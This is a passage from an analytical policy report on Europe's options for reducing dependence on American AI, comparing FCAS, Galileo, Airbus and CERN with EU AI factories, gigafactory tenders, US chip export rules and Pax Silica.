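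On 8 June Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Macron agreed to halt the FCAS fighter jet plan. A German official told AFP that they had concluded the companies "will not be able to come together" (AFP, *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*). Two days later Merz refocused the partnership on the combat cloud (Tran, 2026, *From Fighter to Cloud*).

Dividing the work by country did not save the fighter, and Airbus and Galileo had three advantages it lacked:

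- **A shared requirement.** Airlines wanted roughly the same aircraft whatever their nationality. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither.
- **No partner able to leave easily.** Dassault could build a fighter without Germany. It had done so in the 1980s, when France left the Eurofighter project and Dassault developed the Rafale.
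- **Governments able to push the firms.** Chatham House concludes that ministers have few tools against a company that prefers to go it alone.

Higher defence spending, which American governments had wanted from allies for decades, also made it easier for Germany and France to part ways. RUSI points out that Germany had once accepted compromises on the fighter partly to keep a joint tank project alive. By 2026 German tank makers had plenty of orders, and a much larger defence budget made Berlin more willing to do without France.

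Germany now has to choose another partner. Airbus and seven other companies formed a group called Team Gen 6 within days of the collapse, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. Britain, Italy and Japan's Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) aims to have an aircraft in service by 2035. In October, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Merz a place in GCAP. A German defence ministry paper that month reportedly favoured building with Sweden and Spain instead (Linnemann, 2026, *Schweden oder Briten*).

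Defence minister Boris Pistorius expects a decision by the end of March 2027 (aero.de, 2026, *Pistorius*). He worries that German entry could delay GCAP. The head of Italy's Leonardo, one of GCAP's main contractors, has welcomed German money and know-how but shares the worry about timing (Kington, 2026, *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing*). An aircraft led by Airbus would arrive in the early 2040s. The ministry has also raised the possibility of buying more F-35s (Prior, 2026, *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision*). A project meant to reduce dependence on an American fighter may therefore increase it.

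| | Galileo | Airbus | Joint fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability? | The EU | A European company | Nobody |
| Who pays? | The EU budget, with ESA members in the early phases | Airlines, and governments through launch aid | France, Germany and Spain, until June 2026 |
| Who can stop its use? | The EU for the secure signal; American forces by local jamming | Washington for some exports, through American parts | Either main company could halt the project |
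| What happened to cohesion? | Agreement with Washington in 2004; Britain shut out from 2018 | A trade dispute of 17 years, with little sign of harm to defence | A Franco-German rift, with some joint work surviving |

### Relations with Washington

Galileo probably steadied relations with the United States after first straining them. The two sides settled their dispute by agreement about a year after the invasion of Iraq, even though France and Germany were openly opposing American policy at the time. Most new phones now use both Galileo and GPS. When a fault in Galileo's ground equipment took its signals down for about a week in July 2019, the phones kept working on GPS and few people noticed.

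But Washington accepted Galileo only after the Europeans had agreed to its military demand that they give up the overlapping frequencies. If they had refused, the Pentagon would have faced a signal it could not jam in wartime, and the State Department is very unlikely to have praised that outcome as a historic opportunity.

The Airbus dispute lasted much longer and spread to other industries, but NATO's work continued throughout. Trade officials handled the dispute, and neither side linked it to troops or the defence guarantee in any lasting way. Airbus also gained support in the United States. It opened an assembly line in Alabama in 2015 and buys many engines and parts from American suppliers.

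Those parts also give Washington a say in who can buy Airbus aircraft. Airbus needed a licence from the US Treasury to sell aircraft to Iran, because American components made up more than a tenth of their value. Iran Air ordered 100 aircraft in 2016. Airbus had delivered three when the Trump administration left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and revoked the licences. Airbus lost the rest of the order, although its own governments had approved the sale.

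### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference from frontier AI is time. Airbus was still building the A300 in 2007, 33 years after the first one entered service. Because the aircraft aged slowly, Airbus could survive years of poor sales. A frontier model loses its lead within months. If a European developer took as long as Galileo to go from plan to service, it would have to design for a frontier that nobody can now describe.

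The sums differ just as much. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That is about $10 billion a month, roughly what Galileo cost in total up to 2020. Announced plans often shrink, and a European project could aim lower. The fighter's price of over €100 billion suggests that three governments will at least discuss sums on that scale, but they would have spread the spending over decades.

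Guaranteed return would suit some parts of AI better than others. Governments could spread the data centres that run a finished model across many countries without losing much, since each one serves its own users. Training a frontier model is more like developing Galileo, a single task that is hard to divide among ten national suppliers. A four-and-a-half-month delay over where to put the site would also do much more harm in training. Governments building an AI developer together would have to decide which of these activities to share out.

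France would enter a joint AI project in something like Dassault's position on the fighter, able to leave because it has Mistral, the strongest developer in the EU. The comparison is loose, because Mistral is a young company that depends on American chips, while Dassault has built fighters for generations. Those chips would also leave a European developer as exposed to American licences as Airbus was over Iran.

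Galileo's backers obtained better terms from Washington by committing money years before they had a working system. Allies building AI might do the same, but in 2004 the United States badly wanted something from the Europeans, and it would have to want something again, such as Dutch help in restricting chipmaking equipment. American officials may also resist harder this time, because frontier models find flaws in software that armies rely on. That makes a rival model look more like Galileo's overlapping signal than like an airliner.

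Galileo also did not have to be better than GPS to be worth having. A weaker European AI model could similarly keep public services running through a cut-off, but only if officials had already tested it on their own tasks. Phone users needed no such preparation for Galileo's July 2019 outage because manufacturers had designed phones to receive signals from both systems.

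## CERN and the EU's shared computing centres

European governments have paid for shared machines at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory outside Geneva, since 1954 without a guarantee that their firms would win contracts in return. CERN's 25 members are 20 EU states plus Britain, Israel, Norway, Serbia and Switzerland. In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the EU's planned AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 chips each, "akin to a CERN for AI". The comparison is loose, because member governments fund and govern CERN, while private companies would own the gigafactories and need commercial customers to survive.

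### CERN's rules

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to fundamental research. It bars work for military purposes and requires CERN to make its results generally available. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

Each member has one vote in CERN's governing Council. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds of the members voting. On paper, this gives small contributors a lot of power. The 17 smallest will provide about 23% of the 2026 budget, but they make up just over two-thirds of the members and could outvote the eight that provide the rest.

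The Finance Committee, which advises the Council, partly offsets this with a second voting test. For the committee's vote on CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the majority also had to represent at least 51% of contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5%, so the other 22 members could only just carry such a vote without them.

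Every three years CERN's Council sets each member's share of the budget from its average net national income over the latest three years. It can cap a large member's share or reduce a poorer one's. A state saves little by waiting for others to pay, because if it joins late it must contribute to the machines they have already built. That contribution lowers the other members' bills.

| Member | Share in 2010 | Share in 2026 | Payment in 2026 (million Swiss francs) |
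|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.3% | 20.4% | 252 |
| Britain | 14.6% | 15.1% | 186 |
| France | 15.6% | 13.0% | 160 |
| Italy | 11.6% | 9.6% | 119 |
| Spain | 8.9% | 7.0% | 86 |
| Switzerland | 2.4% | 3.8% | 47 |

The 2026 figures are from CERN's current scale and the older ones are from its 2010 list. The Council changed its method of calculation in December 2025, so incomes may not explain every shift. The 2026 total is 1,232 million francs, or about €1.3 billion.

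CERN usually buys from the lowest bidder, though it lets firms from countries with few contracts match a lower price. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* rates 18 of the 25 members as "poorly balanced" in supply contracts, including Germany and Britain. Those 18 pay about 65% of the budget and have remained members. Contributors can therefore be kept paying without a guaranteed return, at least when the sums are small. Germany pays about three francs per inhabitant a year, and its physicists get to use machines that Germany would not build alone.

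### Departures, a British threat and the next collider

Two members have left CERN, both over money. Yugoslavia, a founding member, left in 1961. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that Austria would leave too, but the chancellor overruled him within days.

Britain came closer to leaving CERN than any other large member. In 1985 a committee under the biologist John Kendrew recommended that Britain stay but cut its spending on particle physics by about a quarter. The government pressed CERN for savings, and the CERN Council asked outside experts to review the laboratory's spending. Britain decided to stay. Its threat to leave carried weight because a departing member's share of the costs falls on the others. The CERN Convention gives them some warning, since a withdrawal takes effect only at the end of the following financial year.

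CERN has also had quarrels over sites. In the 1960s several governments offered land for a much larger accelerator but could not agree on which offer to accept. John Adams, the British engineer leading the project, resolved the dispute in 1970 by proposing to build it beside the existing laboratory, which could feed particles into it. The Convention still allows several laboratories, but CERN has kept its accelerators around Geneva, on land that now extends into France. France left NATO's military command in 1966 but remained a member of CERN.

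CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider, which would need a tunnel of about 91 kilometres, will test the system harder. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said it could not afford its expected share of €4–5 billion out of about €16 billion, as Research Professional News reported in *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*. That would be 25% to 31% of the cost, well above the fifth Germany usually pays. Three other members said then that they were undecided. CERN does not expect its Council to decide on construction until around 2028.

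### The scale applied to an AI data centre

Each CERN member pays a share equal to its income divided by the combined income of all members. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical data centre funded by the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, using rounded economic output for 2025 instead of CERN's three-year average of net income.

The Commission estimates that each gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). A site at the American frontier costs far more. OpenAI's Stargate plan is to spend $500 billion on about ten gigawatts, which is $50 billion (roughly €44 billion) per gigawatt.

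| Member | Output (trillion dollars) | Share | Of a €5 billion site | Of a €44 billion site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 21.0 | 62.7% | €3.1 billion | €27.6 billion |
| Japan | 4.3 | 12.8% | €0.6 billion | €5.6 billion |
| Britain | 4.0 | 11.9% | €0.6 billion | €5.3 billion |
| Canada | 2.3 | 6.9% | €0.3 billion | €3.0 billion |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 5.7% | €0.3 billion | €2.5 billion |

Even the larger site would cost only about 0.15% of the coalition's output in one year. Spread over five years, the cost would still be €8.8 billion a year before counting staff and most of the electricity, nearly seven times CERN's annual budget. The chips would also be outdated within a few years, whereas CERN's present collider runs in a tunnel dug in the 1980s for an earlier machine.

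CERN's contribution scale would reduce free-riding. In the 1966 model of alliances, if everyone shared fully in the benefits, the EU would pay for the whole site and the other four would pay nothing. Under CERN's scale, those four would pay 37% of the cost.

CERN's voting rule would suit this coalition badly. If the EU voted as a single member, it would pay 63% of the cost and have one of the five votes. If its 27 states voted separately, they would have 27 of 31 votes, and the other four members would pay more than a third of the cost with almost no say. Canada or Japan would probably want a rule that spending also needs the consent of some non-EU members.

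If the members capped any one contribution at 50% of the total, the EU's share would fall and its partners' shares would rise, with Britain's going from 11.9% to 16%. CERN has also phased in contributions from poorer countries, charging Romania 35% of its full share in 2011 while it prepared to join.

### EuroHPC and the AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a joint body of the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers for shared use. It has deployed 12, including JUPITER in Germany, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Around them it is developing 19 AI factories, which *AI Factories* (EuroHPC JU) describes as hubs that use this computing power to develop AI models. Each has up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, according to Sieker's *Built for Purpose?* (2025).

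Institutions bid to host an AI factory with their government's backing, and EuroHPC chose the winners in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025. The 19 sites are in 16 countries, and EuroHPC puts the investment at €2.6 billion, less than the cost of one gigafactory. The EU and the host countries share the cost. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of the computing time, up to half of the total, through open calls to researchers, companies and public bodies, and the host country decides who gets the rest. Start-ups and small firms get free support.

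Another 13 countries have "antennas", offices that give local users remote access to an AI factory. Six of the antennas are outside the EU, including one in Britain. The EU has thus been more open with ordinary computing time than it was with Galileo's secure signal.

### The gigafactories

In April 2025 the Commission planned five gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sieker describes a €20 billion fund that was to cover about a third of their capital cost. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, but none of them committed anyone to spending money. The formal call did not open until 30 July 2026.

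The plan had changed by then. The EU now wants up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 chips and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The combined minimum has risen from 500,000 to 600,000 chips, although the minimum for most sites has fallen. The public commitment has shrunk, because public bodies will now commit to buying computing time once the centres are running instead of helping to build them. The EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them.

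The headline sum is €30 billion, of which the Commission expects €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion from the EU and €1 billion from member states is firm, around 7% of the total. Most of the remaining public money depends on an EU budget for 2028 onwards that members have not yet agreed. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reported that France planned to contribute €100 million. France pays CERN about €170 million this year alone.

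Investors have been hesitant. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but none had arrived when the EU moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) again extended the deadline for one of its two lots, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. EuroHPC expects to choose winners in early 2027, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave a target of mid-2028 for starting operations.

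Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, called the tender disappointing in November. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, he told reporters that operators would have to reserve 60% of a site's capacity for public bodies, while public purchases would fill at most 10% to 15% of it. He said his investors could not finance that. Höttges has a motive to complain because he wants better terms, but his company's AI data centre in Munich is sold out and is doubling its number of chips. There is evidently enough demand for a 20-megawatt site, but a gigafactory would need customers for several times that capacity.

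In early December Vodafone and the hosting company Ionos left a bidding group led by the German builder Hochtief, according to *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026), which cites the newspaper Handelsblatt. Other bids are still forming. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three partners want to run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as a single gigafactory.

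The gigafactory tender guarantees operators some sales in advance, which Galileo's failed business plan did not. Bidders now have to decide whether 10% to 15% of capacity is enough.

The programme also does less to end dependence on the United States than its backers suggest. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that European leaders worry others could "weaponize" foreign technology against them. Yet the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The tender also lets the largest cloud companies, which are mostly American, rent capacity as founding customers, and their services may fall outside the sites' sovereignty conditions. In March 2026 the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked EuroHPC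 to exclude any bidding group dominated by non-European cloud companies, but this would still have allowed those companies to be customers.

| | CERN | AI factories | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability? | CERN itself | EuroHPC and host institutions | Private consortia |
| Who pays? | Members, by national income | The EU and host countries | Companies first, then public and private customers |
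| Who can stop its use? | The Council; in practice also France and Switzerland as hosts | EuroHPC and the host; Washington for new chips | The operator and its host state; Washington for new chips |
| What happened to cohesion? | Two departures, one return, repeated quarrels over cost | Wide participation, including outside the EU | No site yet; governments slow to commit money |

### RAISE

The Commission launched a smaller scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), as a pilot in November 2025. It has about €107 million from the EU's research budget and no site of its own. It is meant to link scientists across Europe and give them computing time, data and training, to improve AI and to use it in other sciences. Like CERN, it serves open research, but its pilot budget is less than a tenth of CERN's annual spending. The Commission hopes to enlarge it in the EU budget that starts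 in 2028.

### The case for "a CERN for AI", and the objections

The phrase has meant different things. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus called for a CERN-like international effort in AI research. In 2023 the open-source group LAION petitioned for a public supercomputer with at least 100,000 chips. More recent blueprints propose a multinational developer of frontier models.

A joint laboratory would let allies share the cost, in proportion to income, of a training run that none could afford alone, as the worked example showed. It would also use the gigafactories' computing capacity. Sieker counted 36 models trained with very large amounts of compute by October 2025. American labs had trained 28 of them, and Mistral, the only European contributor, had trained two. He concluded that Europe has too few frontier developers to fill the gigafactories with large training runs. The EU's present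 plan does not include a joint laboratory, which would be such a developer.

CERN's legal status also appeals to allies who fear a cut-off, because no member state's ministry can give orders to CERN's staff. An AI laboratory with the same protection could not receive a letter like the one Washington sent Anthropic in June 2026, but it would still depend on American chips.

Openness is the hardest part of CERN to copy. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the war in Ukraine, but anyone in Russia can still read its papers. This does little harm with physics results, but publishing the weights of a model that finds flaws in software would give every hostile intelligence service the same ability. Copying CERN's ban on military work would also exclude the defence ministries that most need protection from a cut-off, although it might make joining easier for neutral states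 such as Austria and Ireland.

Supporters can reply that a single laboratory could publish its safety research and smaller models while keeping its strongest weights secret. Galileo already offers open and encrypted signals in a similar way, but the EU and Britain quarrelled over the encrypted one. The laboratory's members would need to agree on who gets access to the secret part, and what happens to a member that leaves, before anyone pays for the laboratory.

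CERN's members can share discoveries such as the Higgs boson without hurting one another's firms because those discoveries have little direct commercial value. A joint AI model, however, would compete with Mistral, which France might prefer to fund. The United States might also object to the subsidy, as it did with Airbus. An open laboratory can also benefit companies outside its member states. CERN released the software for the World Wide Web to everyone in 1993, and American companies built most of the largest businesses on it.

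However, commercial value could make the money easier to raise. If the members kept the model closed and charged everyone else for it, governments would have a selfish reason to join. But closing the model would give up much of what people admire about CERN.

Pay is a simpler obstacle. In 2022, 57% of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States and 16% in Britain, France and Germany combined, according to figures Sieker cites. Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025, and one such package would equal about a fifteenth of CERN's annual budget. Particle physicists accept ordinary salaries partly because nobody else has a comparable collider, whereas AI researchers can work for several rich companies. A Council could set its own pay scale, and some people would take less money to work in the open, but ministers would have to defend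 salaries far above their own.

CERN is also slow. Its Council approved the current collider in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008. The American company xAI says it built its first large cluster in 122 days. The gigafactories fall between the two, with more than three years from von der Leyen's announcement to the planned start.

A joint laboratory could save time by renting existing computers, and research on AI safety or medicine does not always need the newest model. These points support the case for an open research institute, which is roughly what RAISE could become, much more than the case for a laboratory meant to replace an American supplier. Such a laboratory would have to keep up with the frontier every year, under a Council that sets its budget by vote and whose members can leave.

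## United States chip export rules and the ranking of allies

The EU's shared computing centres run on chips that American companies design. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a rule limiting how many of those chips most EU members could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. For those four months, a public regulation showed allies how far the US government trusted each of them with AI chips.

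### Three groups of countries

In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions.

Companies in 18 partner countries could buy chips without a licence or a limit. Ten were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The others were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. The rule kept existing bans on China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most countries were in neither group and faced a cap.

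The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 EU members under the cap. They were the 13 states that have joined the EU since 2004 (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia), plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Fourteen of these are also in NATO. The cap also covered Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Türkiye, which stores American nuclear bombs at Incirlik, so 19 of NATO's 32 members fell outside the first group.

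BIS set the limits in its own unit of processing power, in which an H100 scores about 15,800. Converted into H100-equivalents, a capped country had these routes:

| Route | Limit | Counts towards the national cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 per buyer each year | No |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 per country in total, 2025 to 2027 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, if the government signed a security agreement | Up to 100,000 per country | Yes |
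| A local company that BIS had vetted | 40,000 per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
| A vetted company from the first group | 7% of its worldwide computing power in any one capped country | No |

The limits were generous for most users but tight for anyone hoping to build frontier models. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), published by PISM, a Polish institute for international affairs, calculated that Poland then had about 5,000 advanced chips, a tenth of its cap. Microsoft alone reportedly bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 (Euronews, 2025), and one of the EU's planned gigafactories, at 100,000 chips, would have needed twice Poland's cap. A vetted local company could obtain more, but BIS deliberately set its allowance about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

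Even the first group ranked below the United States, because a vetted American company had to keep at least half of its computing power at home.

### A line through the single market

The exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated. A Polish-owned firm with a data centre in Germany did not qualify for Germany's unlimited access. A German buyer also had to certify that it would not pass its chips to a Polish firm without American permission, or rent a Polish firm enough computing power to train a frontier model. Although goods and services are meant to move freely within the EU, a German cloud company would have had to treat a Polish customer differently from a French one.

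The same day, the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Five of the nine supercomputers the EU had commissioned and two of its first AI factories were in capped countries, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025).

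Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said Washington "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", and his ministry said nobody had consulted it, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions ten months of engagement with groups that included foreign allies. Both accounts could be true if Washington talked mainly to the allies it was about to exempt.

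In The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'* (2025), Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, pointed out that NATO's biggest contributors were on the second list. He meant contributions relative to income, and on that measure he had a good case. The five allies that spend the largest shares of GDP on defence in 2026 (Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece) were all outside the first group, while Spain, one of NATO's lowest spenders at the time, was inside. Meeting American demands on defence therefore did not guarantee an ally a place in the first group.

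### The American case for ranking partners

BIS was worried about smuggling and theft. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and it noted that a thief who copies a model's weights can send them anywhere instantly. A country qualified for the first group if its government had measures to prevent the diversion of technology and its companies were likely to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies.

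Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, more than thirteen times the cap for one country. But the known routes run mostly through Southeast Asia. When BIS added licence requirements for particular countries in November 2026 because of diversion risks, it chose Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and no European state.

BIS could still argue that it had to act before smugglers moved to Europe, and that border agencies are weaker in some EU members than in others. EU law sets common rules on exporting sensitive goods, but national authorities enforce them. But chips can cross from Germany to Bulgaria without a customs check, so ranking the two countries separately does little to stop a determined smuggler, and the rule had to rely on promises from the German buyer.

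The argument about data-centre security is stronger, but it supports vetting companies more than ranking countries, because a well-guarded site in Luxembourg is safer than a poorly guarded one in Germany. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out what a vetted operator had to show, including checks on staff, suppliers and ownership. PISM found the basis of the country list unclear, and the German AI researcher Holger Hoos told Science|Business that he could not imagine why Germany would be exempt and Luxembourg not. The main advantage of a country list may be that it is cheaper to run than thousands of inspections.

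### What a rule that never took full effect can show

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The allies' protests may have contributed, but Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule, so the decision is weak evidence that allied complaints influence US policy.

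Nobody was refused chips under the cap, but the episode shows that governments responded to being ranked by asking to move up. Poland sought talks with the new administration, and its digital ministry expected them to last until mid-May, according to Polskie Radio (2025). The Baltic ministers offered to work with both Washington and the Commission. No capped government is known to have cancelled an American contract over the rule, and Poland went on buying American arms. This fits Snyder's prediction that the most dependent allies move closer to a patron who frightens them, though these governments could not have built an alternative supply of chips in four months anyway.

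The clearest damage was to consultation between allies. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) attributes the anger in Poland to the way Washington announced the tiers, but expects defence cooperation to continue. The harshest reaction it reports came from Jarosław Królewski, the founder of a Polish AI company, who said the ranking might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War. He had a business interest in getting more chips, and few Poles outside the industry had reason to notice the rule.

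Uncertainty also continued after the policy ended. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, had complained that nobody could plan multiyear public purchases if each new American president might change how countries were ranked. BIS then left the rule on the books, unenforced, for another 18 months.

### Deals with one government at a time

The Trump administration replaced the published ranking with separate deals. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large. That November, the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100,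 so each licence allowed more computing power than Poland's standard cap.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" AI exports. Groups of American companies would propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the government would support the packages it chose with finance and diplomacy. Such a package is convenient for the buyer but deepens its dependence at every layer, because one government can then cut off the chips, the cloud service and the model.

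As part of a trade deal with the United States, the EU said in an August 2025 joint statement that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work towards American-style security requirements. Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers* reports an analysis that interprets those requirements as a promise to keep the chips from China. The United States promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once the requirements were in place.

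Meanwhile, Washington eased its controls on chip exports to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One of the conditions was that the sales did not reduce supply to American customers. The H200 matches the H100 in processing power and has more memory. A year earlier, the bureau had planned to limit how many chips of this class Portugal could buy.

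Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, attributes the change to Washington's fear that cutting China off would only hand the market to Huawei. Europe has no comparable chipmaker, so Washington has less reason to fear losing European customers. As with Galileo, a buyer with an alternative supplier gets better terms, though here the buyer was China, a rival rather than an ally.

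### Pax Silica and the missing guarantee

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a US-led group to secure the AI hardware supply chain, from minerals and chip factories to data centres. Its founding declaration is not legally binding, so members take on few duties and gain few rights. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and three EU members (Greece, Finland and Sweden) joined before the EU did, according to Euronews (2026).

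The Commission wanted the EU to join as a bloc. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that the member states failed to approve negotiations on 27 March 2026 because France would have voted against them. France disputes that it alone caused the delay. French officials described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. France also wanted the member states to keep control of the process and feared that Washington might play them off against one another. Three countries had joined early, which suggested that it could.

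Reiners writes that France dropped its objection after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's chipmaking machines. National representatives approved membership on 3 June. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission went ahead on the understanding that the August 2025 statement guaranteed the EU's access to advanced chips, and it planned to ask Washington to confirm this.

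Nine days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The EU still signed at a Washington summit later that month, while the order was in force. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to the summit with guaranteed access to American chips and models as his first request. Reiners reports that he did not get even an informal promise.

The Europeans thus made no commitment to follow American export controls, and the Americans made none to supply Europe. The EU also kept its best bargaining asset, the Dutch chipmaking machines, which it might have offered in exchange for a firm guarantee of supply. That trade would have been hard to make because the Dutch government would have borne most of the burden while the other members shared the benefit.

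Reiners argues that Washington could calm Europe by promising access and would give up little by doing so, since ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling would be a clumsy way to coerce anyone. The counter-argument is that a promise offers little reassurance if the next administration can withdraw it, as happened to the diffusion framework within months. A guarantee would need consequences for breaking it, set by a treaty or an agreement on retaliation.

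### The rules in force in late 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion framework, including its cap and its control on model weights. European allies can again buy chips without a quota. The same rule requires licences for the five new countries, including Singapore, whose membership of Pax Silica did not exempt it from American controls.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the requirement in those five countries. An American cloud company can fill a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. The 2025 framework also ranked owners, but it treated French and Japanese companies almost the same as American ones.

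The rule's other main target is remote access. Chinese companies barred from buying the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that supplies Chinese-owned companies with more than about 760 H100-equivalents. This applies worldwide, so a European cloud company with a large Chinese customer needs American permission to expand. Operators that already supply such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future chips.

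| | Diffusion framework, 2025 | Pax Silica | Rules of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the capability? | American chip designers | Each member holds its own part of the supply chain | American chip designers |
| Who pays? | The buyers | Members and their companies | The buyers |
| Who can stop its use? | Washington, for new chips | Each government, under its own export laws | Washington, for new chips and for some cloud customers |
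| What happened to cohesion? | Protests over the ranking and the lack of consultation; defence ties held | The EU joined after a dispute with France, without a guarantee | No cap on European allies; new limits on partners in Asia |

BIS published the rule three days before it took effect and is taking comments until January 2027. The 2025 framework gave companies and governments 120 days before they had to comply, and Poland used that time to argue its case. Under the newer practice, an ally can object only after the rule binds its companies. A European government that objects to a limit on its cloud companies' customers would also have to argue for letting Chinese firms rent restricted chips, which few allies will want to do.

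## The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models

The Biden administration's ranking of allies never took full effect, but the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 applied from the same evening and exempted no ally. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

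### Access before the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on general sale. The programme was meant to let them repair important software before comparable models became common. Until the end of May the participants were about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, plus a few British financial institutions, according to The Next Web. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could also test the model.

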